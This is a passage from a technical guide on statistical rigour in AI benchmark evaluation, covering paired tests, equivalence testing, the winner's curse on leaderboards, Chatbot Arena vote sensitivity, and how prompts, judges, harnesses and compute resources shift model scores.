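Even a benchmark with thousands of tasks may be too small to reliably detect the gaps between models' scores. Kotawala divides the number of tasks in a benchmark by the number needed to detect the observed gap between two models with 80% power. A ratio below 1 means the benchmark is too small for a gap of that size. The ratio was below 1 for 4 of the 9 pairs of adjacent models in the top ten of MMLU-Pro, a harder, 12,032-question successor to MMLU, and for 6 of the 9 after a correction for the grouping of questions by subject. A low ratio does not mean the two models are equal or their order is wrong.

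An evaluator who plans a paired comparison with an ordinary sample-size calculator can easily end up with about half the tasks needed. Many calculators return the number of tasks for each of two separate groups. Multiplying that number by one minus the correlation leaves out the variance of one of the two models. In Kotawala's example, with true scores of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this shortcut gives 515 tasks when the comparison needs 1,028.

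The kind of task added also matters. *Coding Agents Have Converged* estimates that about 26,000 tasks like the present ones would be needed to make the gap between a typical pair of adjacent top-ranked models significant, because the tasks that only one of the two solves are split almost evenly between them. If the split were 60 to 40, about 900 tasks would be enough. Benchmark makers therefore need tasks that test abilities in which leading models differ, but keeping only the tasks that one particular model fails would rig the comparison.

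### When a test finds no difference

Finding no significant difference between two models does not show that they are equal. With the 36-to-26 split, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −1.1 to 5.1 points, so the models could be equally good or Model A could be 5 points better. On a small enough benchmark, almost any two models would show no significant difference. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of programs with machine-checkable proofs, reports no significant difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at writing proofs, and warns that this does not make them equivalent.

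To support a claim that two models are equally good, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator first declares a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then tests whether the true gap lies inside it. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. Each test allows a 5% error rate, so both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin.

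With the 36-to-26 split, the 90% interval runs from −0.6 to 4.6 points, so the models count as equivalent within a 5-point margin but not a 2-point one. For the two tied leaders with 36 disagreements, the interval extends just under 2 points either side of zero, so they would have narrowly met a 2-point margin if someone had set one in advance.

A difference can also be both significant and too small to matter. With the 12-to-2 split, Model A is significantly better, but the 90% interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points lies well within a margin of 5. In *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, four models performed significantly differently in the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, which was inside the declared margin of 10. Someone choosing between models would probably want a narrower margin.

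Claims of equivalence are common for compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 such claims and found that none stated how large a difference would still count as equivalent. In 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, the share of tasks on which their results differed was typically about five times the gap in their scores. The scores were identical in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those the two versions passed different tasks.

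Proving equivalence within a narrow margin takes many tasks. If the models are truly equal, the number needed for 80% power is:

tasks needed = (1.64 + 1.28)² × share of tasks with disagreement / margin²

At the disagreement rate of the 36-to-26 split, a 2-point margin needs about 2,650 tasks, and halving the margin quadruples that number. Singh's tables use 0.84 instead of 1.28, so their task counts are too low. With 0.84, each one-sided test has an 80% chance of succeeding, but the chance that both succeed is only 60%. For two compressed versions of one model that disagreed on 17.7% of tasks, Singh's formula gives 2,730 tasks, but an 80% chance that both tests succeed takes about 3,800. If the models truly differ a little, even more tasks are needed.

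An evaluator who has not chosen a margin can report what Kaplan calls an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. For the 36-to-26 split, that range is from −4.6 to +4.6 points. Readers can then judge whether a difference of that size would matter to them.

### When a full comparison isn't possible

**If nobody has published the task-level results**, the evaluator can use the formula for independent scores, which overstates the uncertainty when the models tend to pass the same tasks. Chandrahas did this for nine models' published MMLU scores, on 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant after a correction for the number of pairs compared. Paired data might have shown that some of those three were significant. Wang's rule of thumb usually gives a closer estimate of the uncertainty, but it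 can understate it.

A developer who will not release task-level results could still publish the correlation between the two models' results. Miller shows that this is enough for the paired standard error:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation)

The correlation would be 0.64 for the 36-to-26 split and 0.92 for the 12-to-2 split, so a reader could use it to tell the two splits apart.

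**The models ran on different subsets of the tasks.** If the subsets overlap and task-level results are available, the evaluator can compare the models on the shared tasks alone. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, so a fair comparison with its results would use the other 484. If the subsets do not overlap, the formula for independent scores applies as long as both are random samples of the same benchmark. It does not apply if one evaluator dropped the hardest tasks. Evaluators also need to treat tasks that crashed or ran out of time the same way, because one may count them as failures and another may leave them out.

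When repeated runs cost too much, a paired test on one run per model is still valid. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two harnesses, and found that the score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The paired test accounts for this inconsistency because it adds disagreements between the two models' results, which widen the confidence interval. But the test will miss small differences, so the evaluator should report the smallest difference it could detect alongside the result. A single run also cannot reveal anything that shifts all its results together, such as a change in the harness.

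On some multiple-choice tests, evaluators can remove prediction noise with less computation than repeated runs require. If the model answers immediately, without writing out its reasoning first, the evaluator may be able to read the probability the model assigns to the right choice. Miller recommends using that probability as the score for the question, which gives the same result as averaging over unlimited runs.

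### The case for releasing task-level results

Publishing the result for each task would remove the first obstacle and make the second easier to handle. SWE-bench's maintainers already do this for most entries, so outsiders could test the leaderboard without running any models. Wang asks leaderboards to release several results per task where possible, so that others can separate prediction noise from data noise.

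*Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an average cannot show whether individual tasks work as intended or what a benchmark measures. In a set of 1,000 simple deduction problems about which animals fear which, the paper found that the tasks fell into three groups according to the correct answer, such as "wolf" or "mouse". The models' scores therefore partly reflected a preference for naming certain animals, which the averages could not show. The paper's public collection, OpenEval, holds more than 8 million responses and scores on over 225,000 tasks from 64 datasets.

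The main objection to publishing results for each task is that releasing the tasks and answers makes contamination more likely, and some researchers would rather encrypt test data or restrict access to it. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy favours whoever holds the data, and that open results help outsiders detect contamination. That reply is only partly convincing, since a model can still train on anything published openly. But a paired comparison needs only a table that identifies each task by a code and shows whether each model passed it. A developer can publish this table even for a secret test, because it doesn't include the questions or answers.

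## Ranking many models without rewarding luck

The tests in the previous section assume that the evaluator chose the two models before seeing their scores. A leaderboard sorts every model by score, so the top model is likely to be lucky as well as good, and its score is probably too high.

### The winner's curse

Suppose ten models would each pass 75% of tasks in the long run, and each attempts a benchmark of 500 tasks. The standard error of each score is 1.9 points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points too high on average, or 1.54 standard errors. The leaderboard will typically show the top model at 78% and the bottom one at 72%, although all ten are equally good. With 100 such models, the top score would average about 80%.

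This is called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, such as those for oil leases, where the company that most overestimates a lease's value tends to win it and overpay.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval does not account for this selection. It covers the true score 95% of the time for a model chosen in advance. In this example, the winner's interval extends 3.8 points either way, but it would include the true score of 75% only about 78% of the time.

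Inflation is usually smaller in practice, because models that attempt the same tasks tend to be lucky together, and only the luck that differs between them helps one model win. If every pair of models has correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, which is typical of paired comparisons, the 3 points become about 2.1.

The inflation is also smaller when the leading models differ more in ability. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues simulated two models with independent errors on 500 tasks. When the true pass rates were 50% and 50.5%, the worse model won 43% of the time, and the winner's score was 1.2 points too high on average. When the rates were 50% and 60%, the expected inflation was less than 0.01 points.

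Keeping the test secret does not help, because the inflation comes from sorting noisy scores and not from contamination.

### Estimating the inflation

With unlimited fresh tasks, an evaluator could rank the models on many new sets of 500 and see how far the winner's score usually exceeds its long-run average. Xu and colleagues approximate this by resampling the benchmark's own tasks. Their method, called RULER, works as follows:

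1. Arrange the results in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model. Draw m rows at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Drawing whole rows preserves the correlations between models. For a benchmark of N tasks, m is N to the power 0.9, rounded down, so 500 tasks give resamples of 268.
2. Score and rank all the models on the tasks drawn. Repeat this 5,000 times.
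3. For each rank, take the model that held it in each resample, and subtract that model's score on the full benchmark from its score in the resample. Average these differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because chance errors are larger on 268 tasks than on 500.
5. Subtract the result from the published score at that rank.

In symbols:

adjustment for rank k = √(m/N) × average of (resample score − full score) for the model at rank k

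For first place on SWE-bench Verified, the average excess in the resamples is about 1.5 points, which rescaling reduces to 1.12. Two entries tie for first, so each gets the average of the first- and second-place adjustments, which is 0.90 points.

The ordinary bootstrap would draw a full 500 tasks each time, and it fails when models are tied. Suppose two models are equally good, but one is a point ahead by luck. The bootstrap treats that lead as real, so the lucky model averages a point ahead across resamples and wins too often. As a result, the bootstrap underestimates how much selecting the top scorer inflates the winning score. Smaller resamples are noisier, so an accidental lead has less effect on which model wins.

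Xu and colleagues simulated 100 benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew every model's true score. The winner's score was too high by 1.41 points on average. Correcting it with the ordinary bootstrap reduced this error to 0.46 points, and using the smaller resamples reduced it to 0.21.

The main assumptions of the theory behind the method are that the set of models is fixed, that the tasks are independent draws from one population, and that the models form clearly separated groups, with all models in a group exactly equal. The models' results on a task can be correlated in any way. Under these assumptions, the original inflation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of tasks, N, grows, and the inflation left after the adjustment shrinks faster.

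The proof also requires m to become a negligible fraction of N, which is far from true in practice. If m = N^0.9, m is 54% of N with 500 tasks and would not fall to 10% until the benchmark had ten billion tasks. The simulations are therefore better evidence for the method than the theory is.

### From rank probabilities to tiers

The same resamples show how uncertain the order is. RULER calculates the share of resamples in which each model takes each rank, and puts these shares in a matrix with models as rows and ranks as columns. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders take first place in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-placed entry does so in 26.4%.

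A model's rank interval is the range of places it could plausibly hold. To get an 80% interval, RULER drops about 10% of the model's resampled ranks from each end. It then forms tiers from the top of the leaderboard down. A model joins the current tier if at least one rank lies in its interval and in the intervals of all the models already there. Otherwise it starts a new tier. Requiring a shared rank prevents a chain of overlapping neighbours from putting two models with no rank in common in the same tier.

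These are the results for the top of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when it had 173 entries:

| Place | Entry | Score | Adjusted score | 80% rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | live-SWE with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| 1–2 | Sonar with Claude 4.5 Opus | 79.2% | 78.3% | 1–6 |
| 3 | TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1–7 |
| 4 | live-SWE with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.7% | 2–13 |
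| 5–7 | Three tied entries | 76.8% | 76.2% | 3–15 or 3–16 |

The leading tier has 13 entries, each with a rank interval that includes sixth place. Adjustment reduces the leaders' margin over third place from 0.4 to 0.1 points.

During 2025, the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of these gains were smaller than the 0.9 points of inflation estimated for the current leaders. Some of those seven may still have been real improvements, but confirming a record requires a direct test against the previous leader.

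Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. It lowered the first-place model's score by 0.09 to 3.86 points, and by more than 1 point on seven of the benchmarks. On 12 of the 14, more than one model was in the leading tier. The largest adjustment was on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks. The leader's score there fell from 86.8% to 82.9%, and 19 of the 81 models shared the leading tier. The smallest adjustment was on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, and two models still shared the leading tier there.

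Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would need about 630 tasks to reduce the expected inflation to 1 point, and about 2,500 to reduce it to half a point.

### How well the adjustment works

To test the adjustments on real data, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves. They ranked the models and calculated the adjustments on one half, then scored the same models on the held-out half. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the adjustments reduced the error at first place from 2.38 points to 0.73. The errors at second to fifth place fell by about half.

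The adjustment worked less well in some cases than it did on average. On the LiveBench instruction-following tasks, the winner's score was still 3.2 points too high after adjustment. On the LiveBench language tasks, the third-place score was 1.6 points too low before adjustment and 3.0 points too low after it.

The adjustment also removes only the average effect of selection, so a particular winner may still have been much luckier or less lucky than average. In the simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the winner's score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. An adjusted score of 78.3% therefore still has a wide margin of error.

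**Related tasks** affect the tiers more than the scores. The 500 tasks come from 12 software projects, so they are not fully independent. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from a project vary together, the first-place adjustment hardly changed, from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the leading tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. Allowing for related tasks thus made the order look more certain, which may seem odd. Part of the reason may be that this version did not use smaller resamples. RULER rescales its score adjustments to 500 tasks but not its rank probabilities, so its rank intervals can be too wide when models really differ. Twelve projects are also too few for a reliable calculation, so it is unclear whether the leading tier should have 4 entries or 13.

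**The size of the resamples** is a matter of judgment, because no rule gives the best power for a particular benchmark. Xu and colleagues set the power at 0.9 before looking at the results. On SWE-bench Verified, lowering it to 0.4 leaves only 12 tasks in each resample and raises the first-place adjustment from 1.12 to 1.91 points. Of the powers tried, from 0.4 to 0.9, 0.9 gave the smallest adjustment on all 14 benchmarks. In simulations, lower powers did better when all the models were tied, and higher powers did better when the models were far apart. The choice made little difference when the models were closely spaced.

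The 80% level is also a choice. The leading tier has 15 entries at 90%, 24 at 95%, and 29 at 99%, so an evaluator who reports "13 models in the leading tier" needs to give the level as well. As with any non-significant difference, sharing a tier does not prove that models are equally good.

**The pool of models** is also fixed and includes only the leaderboard's entries. If a developer tried 20 versions of a model and submitted the best, the other 19 do not appear in the table, so RULER can't account for that selection. It can't correct for broken tasks or contamination either.

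### Leaderboards built on votes

Some leaderboards rank models by people's preferences instead of correct answers. The best known is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena. As *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, a visitor asks a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

A model's share of wins would be a poor measure of quality, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score such that:

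chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring model a 73% chance. The software finds the scores that make the votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss, then converts them to a scale on which typical scores are above 1,000. Two models that have never been matched directly can be compared if a chain of other matches connects them.

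Each score has a 95% confidence interval. The site used to calculate these by resampling the votes, but LMArena has since replaced the bootstrap with a direct formula. Arena also publishes a "rank spread" for each model, based on all the intervals:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose whole interval is above this model's interval

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval

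This method checks whether intervals overlap, so it can treat two models as tied when a direct test of their difference would separate them. The intervals can also be too narrow. Their calculation assumes that votes are independent, but one person may vote many times, and visitors to the site may differ from other users.

### When two votes change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. They confirmed every change in rank this way, though the search may have missed smaller sets.

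Removing just two votes from a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In the two removed votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such an upset has a large effect because it is very unlikely under the Bradley–Terry model.

Ranking by confidence intervals gave more protection, but not much. Removing 29 votes, or 0.05%, changed which models shared first place.

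These are worst cases. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes (about 575) at random, the top model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other leaderboard they tested, the leader stayed first in all 100. A confidence interval estimates how much the scores would change with another random sample of votes, whereas the worst-case check shows whether a conclusion depends on a few particular votes. The two-vote result therefore doesn't show that the whole leaderboard is worthless, but it does show that the order of two nearly equal models was unsettled.

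Nor is the problem peculiar to AI. In a set of 109,892 professional basketball games, removing 17 changed the top team.

MT-Bench was much more stable. Changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of its 3,355 human votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions explain this. But MT-Bench compared only six models, so larger gaps between them may account for some of the difference.

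### Testing many variants and publishing the best

A developer can create a winner's curse before a model reaches the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that in the period before Llama 4's release, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena and Google tested 10. Developers could see the scores privately and did not have to publish the weaker ones. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

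The highest-scoring variant may be better than the others, luckier with its votes, or both, but only the luck inflates its score. Singh and colleagues simulated the combined gain from quality and luck, and their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

The operator, LMArena, rejected these figures. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the simulation drew the variants' scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this width determined the result. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* reports a different simulation, using real Arena data and identical variants, in which luck added about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The effect faded as new votes came in.

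The objection is right about luck, but 11 points can still change a model's place on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise, and the 17-point gap is indeed only about 1.1 times its standard error. But a developer who can choose which score to publish will choose the higher one, so noise raises published scores on average.

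The operator also argues that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best variant. That is reasonable if the public gets the same variant and the reader cares about voters' preferences. Neither condition held for Llama 4. The leaderboard listed a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to please voters. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and promised to add the publicly released version (quoted in Willison, 2025).

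Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena permanently publish the score of every variant and limit how many a developer can test at once, for example to three. LMArena chose a milder remedy. It said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release.

The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* is broader in that any score based on votes from before a model's release is now preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive, however many variants the developer tested. A model offered on the site before its public release must also be identical to the version the developer intends to release. But developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the variants they don't want.

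A score based only on new votes is free of the inflation, for the same reason that the second half of a split benchmark gives a fair score for a model chosen on the first half. If the site instead adds 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, about three fifths of the inflation remains, or nearly 7 of the 11 points.

Wang's figures for closely related models on SWE-bench Verified, a fixed benchmark, imply that if 20 equally good versions were each run once, the top score would be about 2.5 points too high. Most of that error comes from inconsistency between runs, and scoring the chosen version on a new run would remove that part. Luck in the choice of tasks would remain until someone tested the model on new ones.

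## Testing whether the score survives changes that should not matter

The intervals and rankings in the previous sections mostly hold the prompt, the harness and the computers fixed. An ordinary confidence interval therefore doesn't account for, say, a five-point drop when another evaluator words the instructions differently. Stability is how little a score moves when such details change, and an evaluator can measure it by changing them on purpose.

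### How to run a stability check

1. State what the score is meant to show, then list the details that should not affect it. These may include the prompt's wording, the answer format, the order of the answer options, the harness, the judge model and the computing resources.
2. Prepare several versions of each detail before seeing any scores.
3. Run every model on every version with the same tasks, and run at least one version again with nothing changed.
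4. Where a version gives unusual scores, read the model's answers to find out why.
5. Report each model's average, its spread across versions and its spread across identical reruns.

The second step is the hardest because a change that looks harmless can alter the task. Messing requires all versions of a prompt to keep the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method, and treats a change to any of these as a separate experiment. Reordering the answer options easily meets this standard. Telling a model to reply with a single letter may not, because it can stop the model from working through the problem in writing.

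Taking away a model's tools is a change that should affect its score. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that the score of OpenAI's o4-mini on MatSciBench, a materials science test, fell from 74% to 38% without tools. That drop measures how much the tools contribute, not how stable the score is. The same study found that prompt design moved scores by 5 to 9 points, in opposite directions on different types of task, so no single prompt is best for everything.

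### CreditAudit's average and fluctuation

*CreditAudit* (Song et al., February 2026) applies this kind of check to 13 models. Each model answered the same multiple-choice questions under ten system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user's question. The prompts differed in style; for example, some asked for concise answers and others for caution. The questions came from three benchmarks, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA, the last of which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The published scores are all whole percentages, which implies 100 questions per benchmark.

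If S(t) is a model's average score on the three benchmarks under prompt t, and T is the number of prompts, then:

μ = average of S(t) over all T prompts

σ = √(Σ(S(t) − μ)² / (T − 1))

The average μ describes the model's ability, and the fluctuation σ is the standard deviation of its score across prompts. Song and colleagues divide the 13 models into quartiles by σ and give each quartile a grade in the style of a credit rating. A model gets AAA if σ is at most 1.30 points, AA up to 1.57, A up to 2.04, and BBB above that.

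Two models with nearly equal averages received very different grades:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 67.27 | 66.80 |
| Lowest and highest score | 63.3 and 70.3 | 64.3 and 69.3 |
| Overall fluctuation | 2.63 | 1.51 |
| Grade | BBB | AA |
| Fluctuation on GPQA | 5.78 | 3.77 |
| Fluctuation on TruthfulQA | 2.81 | 3.45 |
| Fluctuation on MMLU-Pro | 11.07 | 3.84 |

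Flash-Lite has the higher average, but GLM-4.5 scored higher under six of the ten prompts. An evaluator who used only one prompt could have ranked either model first.

Flash-Lite's fluctuation was 11.07 points on MMLU-Pro but only 2.63 overall, and the scores for each prompt confirm both figures. Flash-Lite scored between 71% and 77% on MMLU-Pro under eight of the prompts, and 51% and 45% under the other two. The overall fluctuation is smaller partly because averaging three benchmarks divides a swing on one of them by three. Flash-Lite also did better than usual on GPQA and TruthfulQA under the same two prompts, which offset part of the fall. If the three benchmarks had moved independently, the overall fluctuation would have been about 4.3 points.

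The overall figure therefore hides a sharp drop that would matter to anyone whose work resembles MMLU-Pro. A standard deviation also doesn't show whether a score always varies or is usually steady and occasionally drops sharply. Without the two bad prompts, Flash-Lite's fluctuation on MMLU-Pro would be only 1.8 points. The evaluator should report the fluctuation for each benchmark, as *CreditAudit* does, along with the lowest score.

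The cause of the collapse is unclear. One of the prompt styles in *CreditAudit* tells the model to output only the letter of its choice, which could have prevented written reasoning. The scoring software may also have failed to find the answers in Flash-Lite's replies. Messing had a similar problem with a version of the MMLU prompt that did not tell the model to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before the answer. Messing attributes only 2.7% of the variance on MMLU to prompts, but that figure leaves out this version. Counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised it to 70%.

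### How much of the fluctuation is noise

*CreditAudit*'s results came from ten different prompts, but also from ten separate runs, so the fluctuation includes prediction noise. Song and colleagues report no reruns, so nobody can tell how much of the fluctuation the prompts caused. Roughly:

observed variance across prompts = variance due to prompts + run-to-run variance / number of questions

GPT-4.1's run-to-run variance on the LeetCode problems was 0.055. A model with that variance would fluctuate by about 1.4 points on 300 questions even if the prompts had no effect. That much noise would account for about 80% of GLM-4.5's variance and a quarter of Flash-Lite's. The models in *CreditAudit* may be more or less consistent than GPT-4.1. The steadiest, Seed-1.6-Flash, had a total fluctuation of only 0.63 points.

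Song and colleagues found that the average score of all 13 models was nearly the same under every prompt. This makes it unlikely that some prompts were harder for all the models, but it does not rule out noise in individual models' scores, because that noise would largely cancel out in the average.

Ten prompts are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, which is 1.8 to 4.8 points for Flash-Lite and 1.0 to 2.8 for GLM-4.5. Flash-Lite's variance is 3.0 times GLM-4.5's, but with ten prompts the ratio would have to exceed 4.0 to be significant at the 5% level. The evidence that GLM-4.5 is really steadier is therefore weak, even though the two models' grades are two steps apart.

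The grades also depend on the other models in the pool. About a quarter of the models will get BBB even if all of them are very steady. If Song and colleagues had left out the four AAA models, GLM-4.5 would have risen from AA to AAA with the same answers. Fixed limits, such as 1 and 2 points, would avoid this problem.

The same dependence affects other relative measures. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses and calculated how much better or worse each combination did than expected from the model's and harness's averages. Removing one model from the pool lowered the figure for GLM-5.3-Flash in the Goose harness from +4.62 to +1.92 points.

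### Adding prompts and judges to the standard error

*CreditAudit* reports the effect of prompts as a separate figure, whereas Messing includes it in the standard error of the score. Messing calls the approach total evaluation error, after a method that survey researchers use to add up the errors from every stage of a survey. The evaluator runs a pilot with several prompts and judges, then uses a mixed model to estimate how much of the variance each contributes. Leaving out the terms for temperature, the variance of the final score is:

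variance = tasks/N + prompts/V + judges/M + (tasks × prompts)/NV + (tasks × judges)/NM + (prompts × judges)/VM + remaining noise/NVMR

Each word stands for the variance from the source it names. The score averages over N tasks, V prompts, M judges and R repeats. The combined terms cover cases where the effect of one source depends on another. For example, a judge may be stricter than the others about medical advice but not about hate speech.

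On AILuminate, Messing used three judges to rate 141 answers that four AI models had given to 36 test questions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the combination of prompt and judge accounted for another 12.4%. Neither shrinks as tasks are added, so even an unlimited number of tasks would lower the standard error by at most a quarter. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would lower it by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original and lower the error by only another 5%.

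In the safety and ideology-labelling applications that Messing studied, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were about two to three times as large. Using a single prompt is less of a problem on MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of judges. The models' average score on MMLU ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across Messing's four versions of the prompt.

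Three judges and 36 questions are not enough to establish the exact share of the variance due to judges. The general result is more reliable. All the terms involving judges together made up 73% of the variance, and this share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped any one judge. The judges also agreed on most answers. About 94% were clearly safe, and the variance came mainly from borderline cases.

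Whether the interval should include these terms depends on the claim. If the claim is about how often a model gives unsafe answers, whoever judges them, the interval needs to account for the choice of judge. If the claim is only about the verdicts of a fixed panel, Messing's intervals are too wide. In simulations, they covered the true value 99% to 100% of the time instead of 95%. Averaging over judges does not correct a mistake that all of them make.

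### Changing the harness

Messing treats the harness of an AI agent as another version of the prompt, and some reported effects of changing it are large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Epoch AI found that SWE-bench Verified scores differed between harnesses by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

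Most comparisons of harnesses use a single run of each, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* showed that single-run scores of the same setup can differ by up to 6 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) included reruns when it tested seven models in three widely used harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harness changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one harness. No harness was consistently the best. On a larger set of 445 tasks, four models scored an average of 0.2 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2 points.

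But the harness did matter for some models. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The lower score coincided with replies that hit the output limit, which OpenCode did not continue. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent over two runs. An evaluator who tested only one of these models could have concluded that OpenCode was the worst harness or the best, depending on the model.

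Liu and Han used mature harnesses and connected them carefully, so their results do not refute the earlier reports. They cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Part of a reported harness effect may therefore come from a faulty connection. Epoch AI notes that the harness affects weaker models most.

Across many agent benchmarks, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between harnesses. That supports choosing the model first, but averaging over models would hide the effects of a harness that helps one model and hurts another.

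Such interactions make rankings of models less reliable than rankings of specific combinations of model and harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimated the reliability of both kinds of ranking for nine benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.935 to 0.994 for the combinations, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, only from 0.148 to 0.153. Most of these benchmarks had results from only two harnesses, so the estimates are rough, but testing more harnesses would clearly help more than adding tasks.

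Messing found a similar problem with the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns, and they separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Differences in how well each model suits each harness had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. When Messing's intervals included this variation and the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, they separated none of the pairs. A buyer who has already chosen a harness can leave out the variation between harnesses and compare the models in that harness.

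### Memory, time limits and providers

An agent that runs programs needs memory and processing power, so its score can depend on the computers it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six resource levels, with the same harness and tasks. The score was 6 points higher with no resource limit than at the strictest level, where the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory.

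Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that failed through infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly, because the model would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while the score rose by almost 4 points. The model could now install large software packages and run memory-intensive tests, which made some tasks easier.

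The amount of memory is therefore irrelevant only within a certain range. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. A very tight limit also favours some models over others. On one statistical task, some models started by installing a standard set of packages and ran out of memory, while others implemented the mathematics from scratch and stayed within the limit.

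The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent benchmarks until evaluators have documented and matched their setups. This advice is sensible but based largely on one benchmark and one company's models, so 3 points is not a general threshold.

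Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, and gave every task a time limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely reach. Its version numbers now show whether old scores remain comparable. If the first number changes, evaluators must run the models again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the old answers, and if the third changes, they need to do neither.

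The company that hosts a model can also change its score. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies, four times each, and found that every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut off answers early or returned empty ones, and others rejected requests because of rate limits. In one case, the service that relayed the requests did not pass the host the correct setting for how much the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch counted such errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which shows how much they can lower a score if an evaluator doesn't notice them. Newly released models had more of these problems than established ones.

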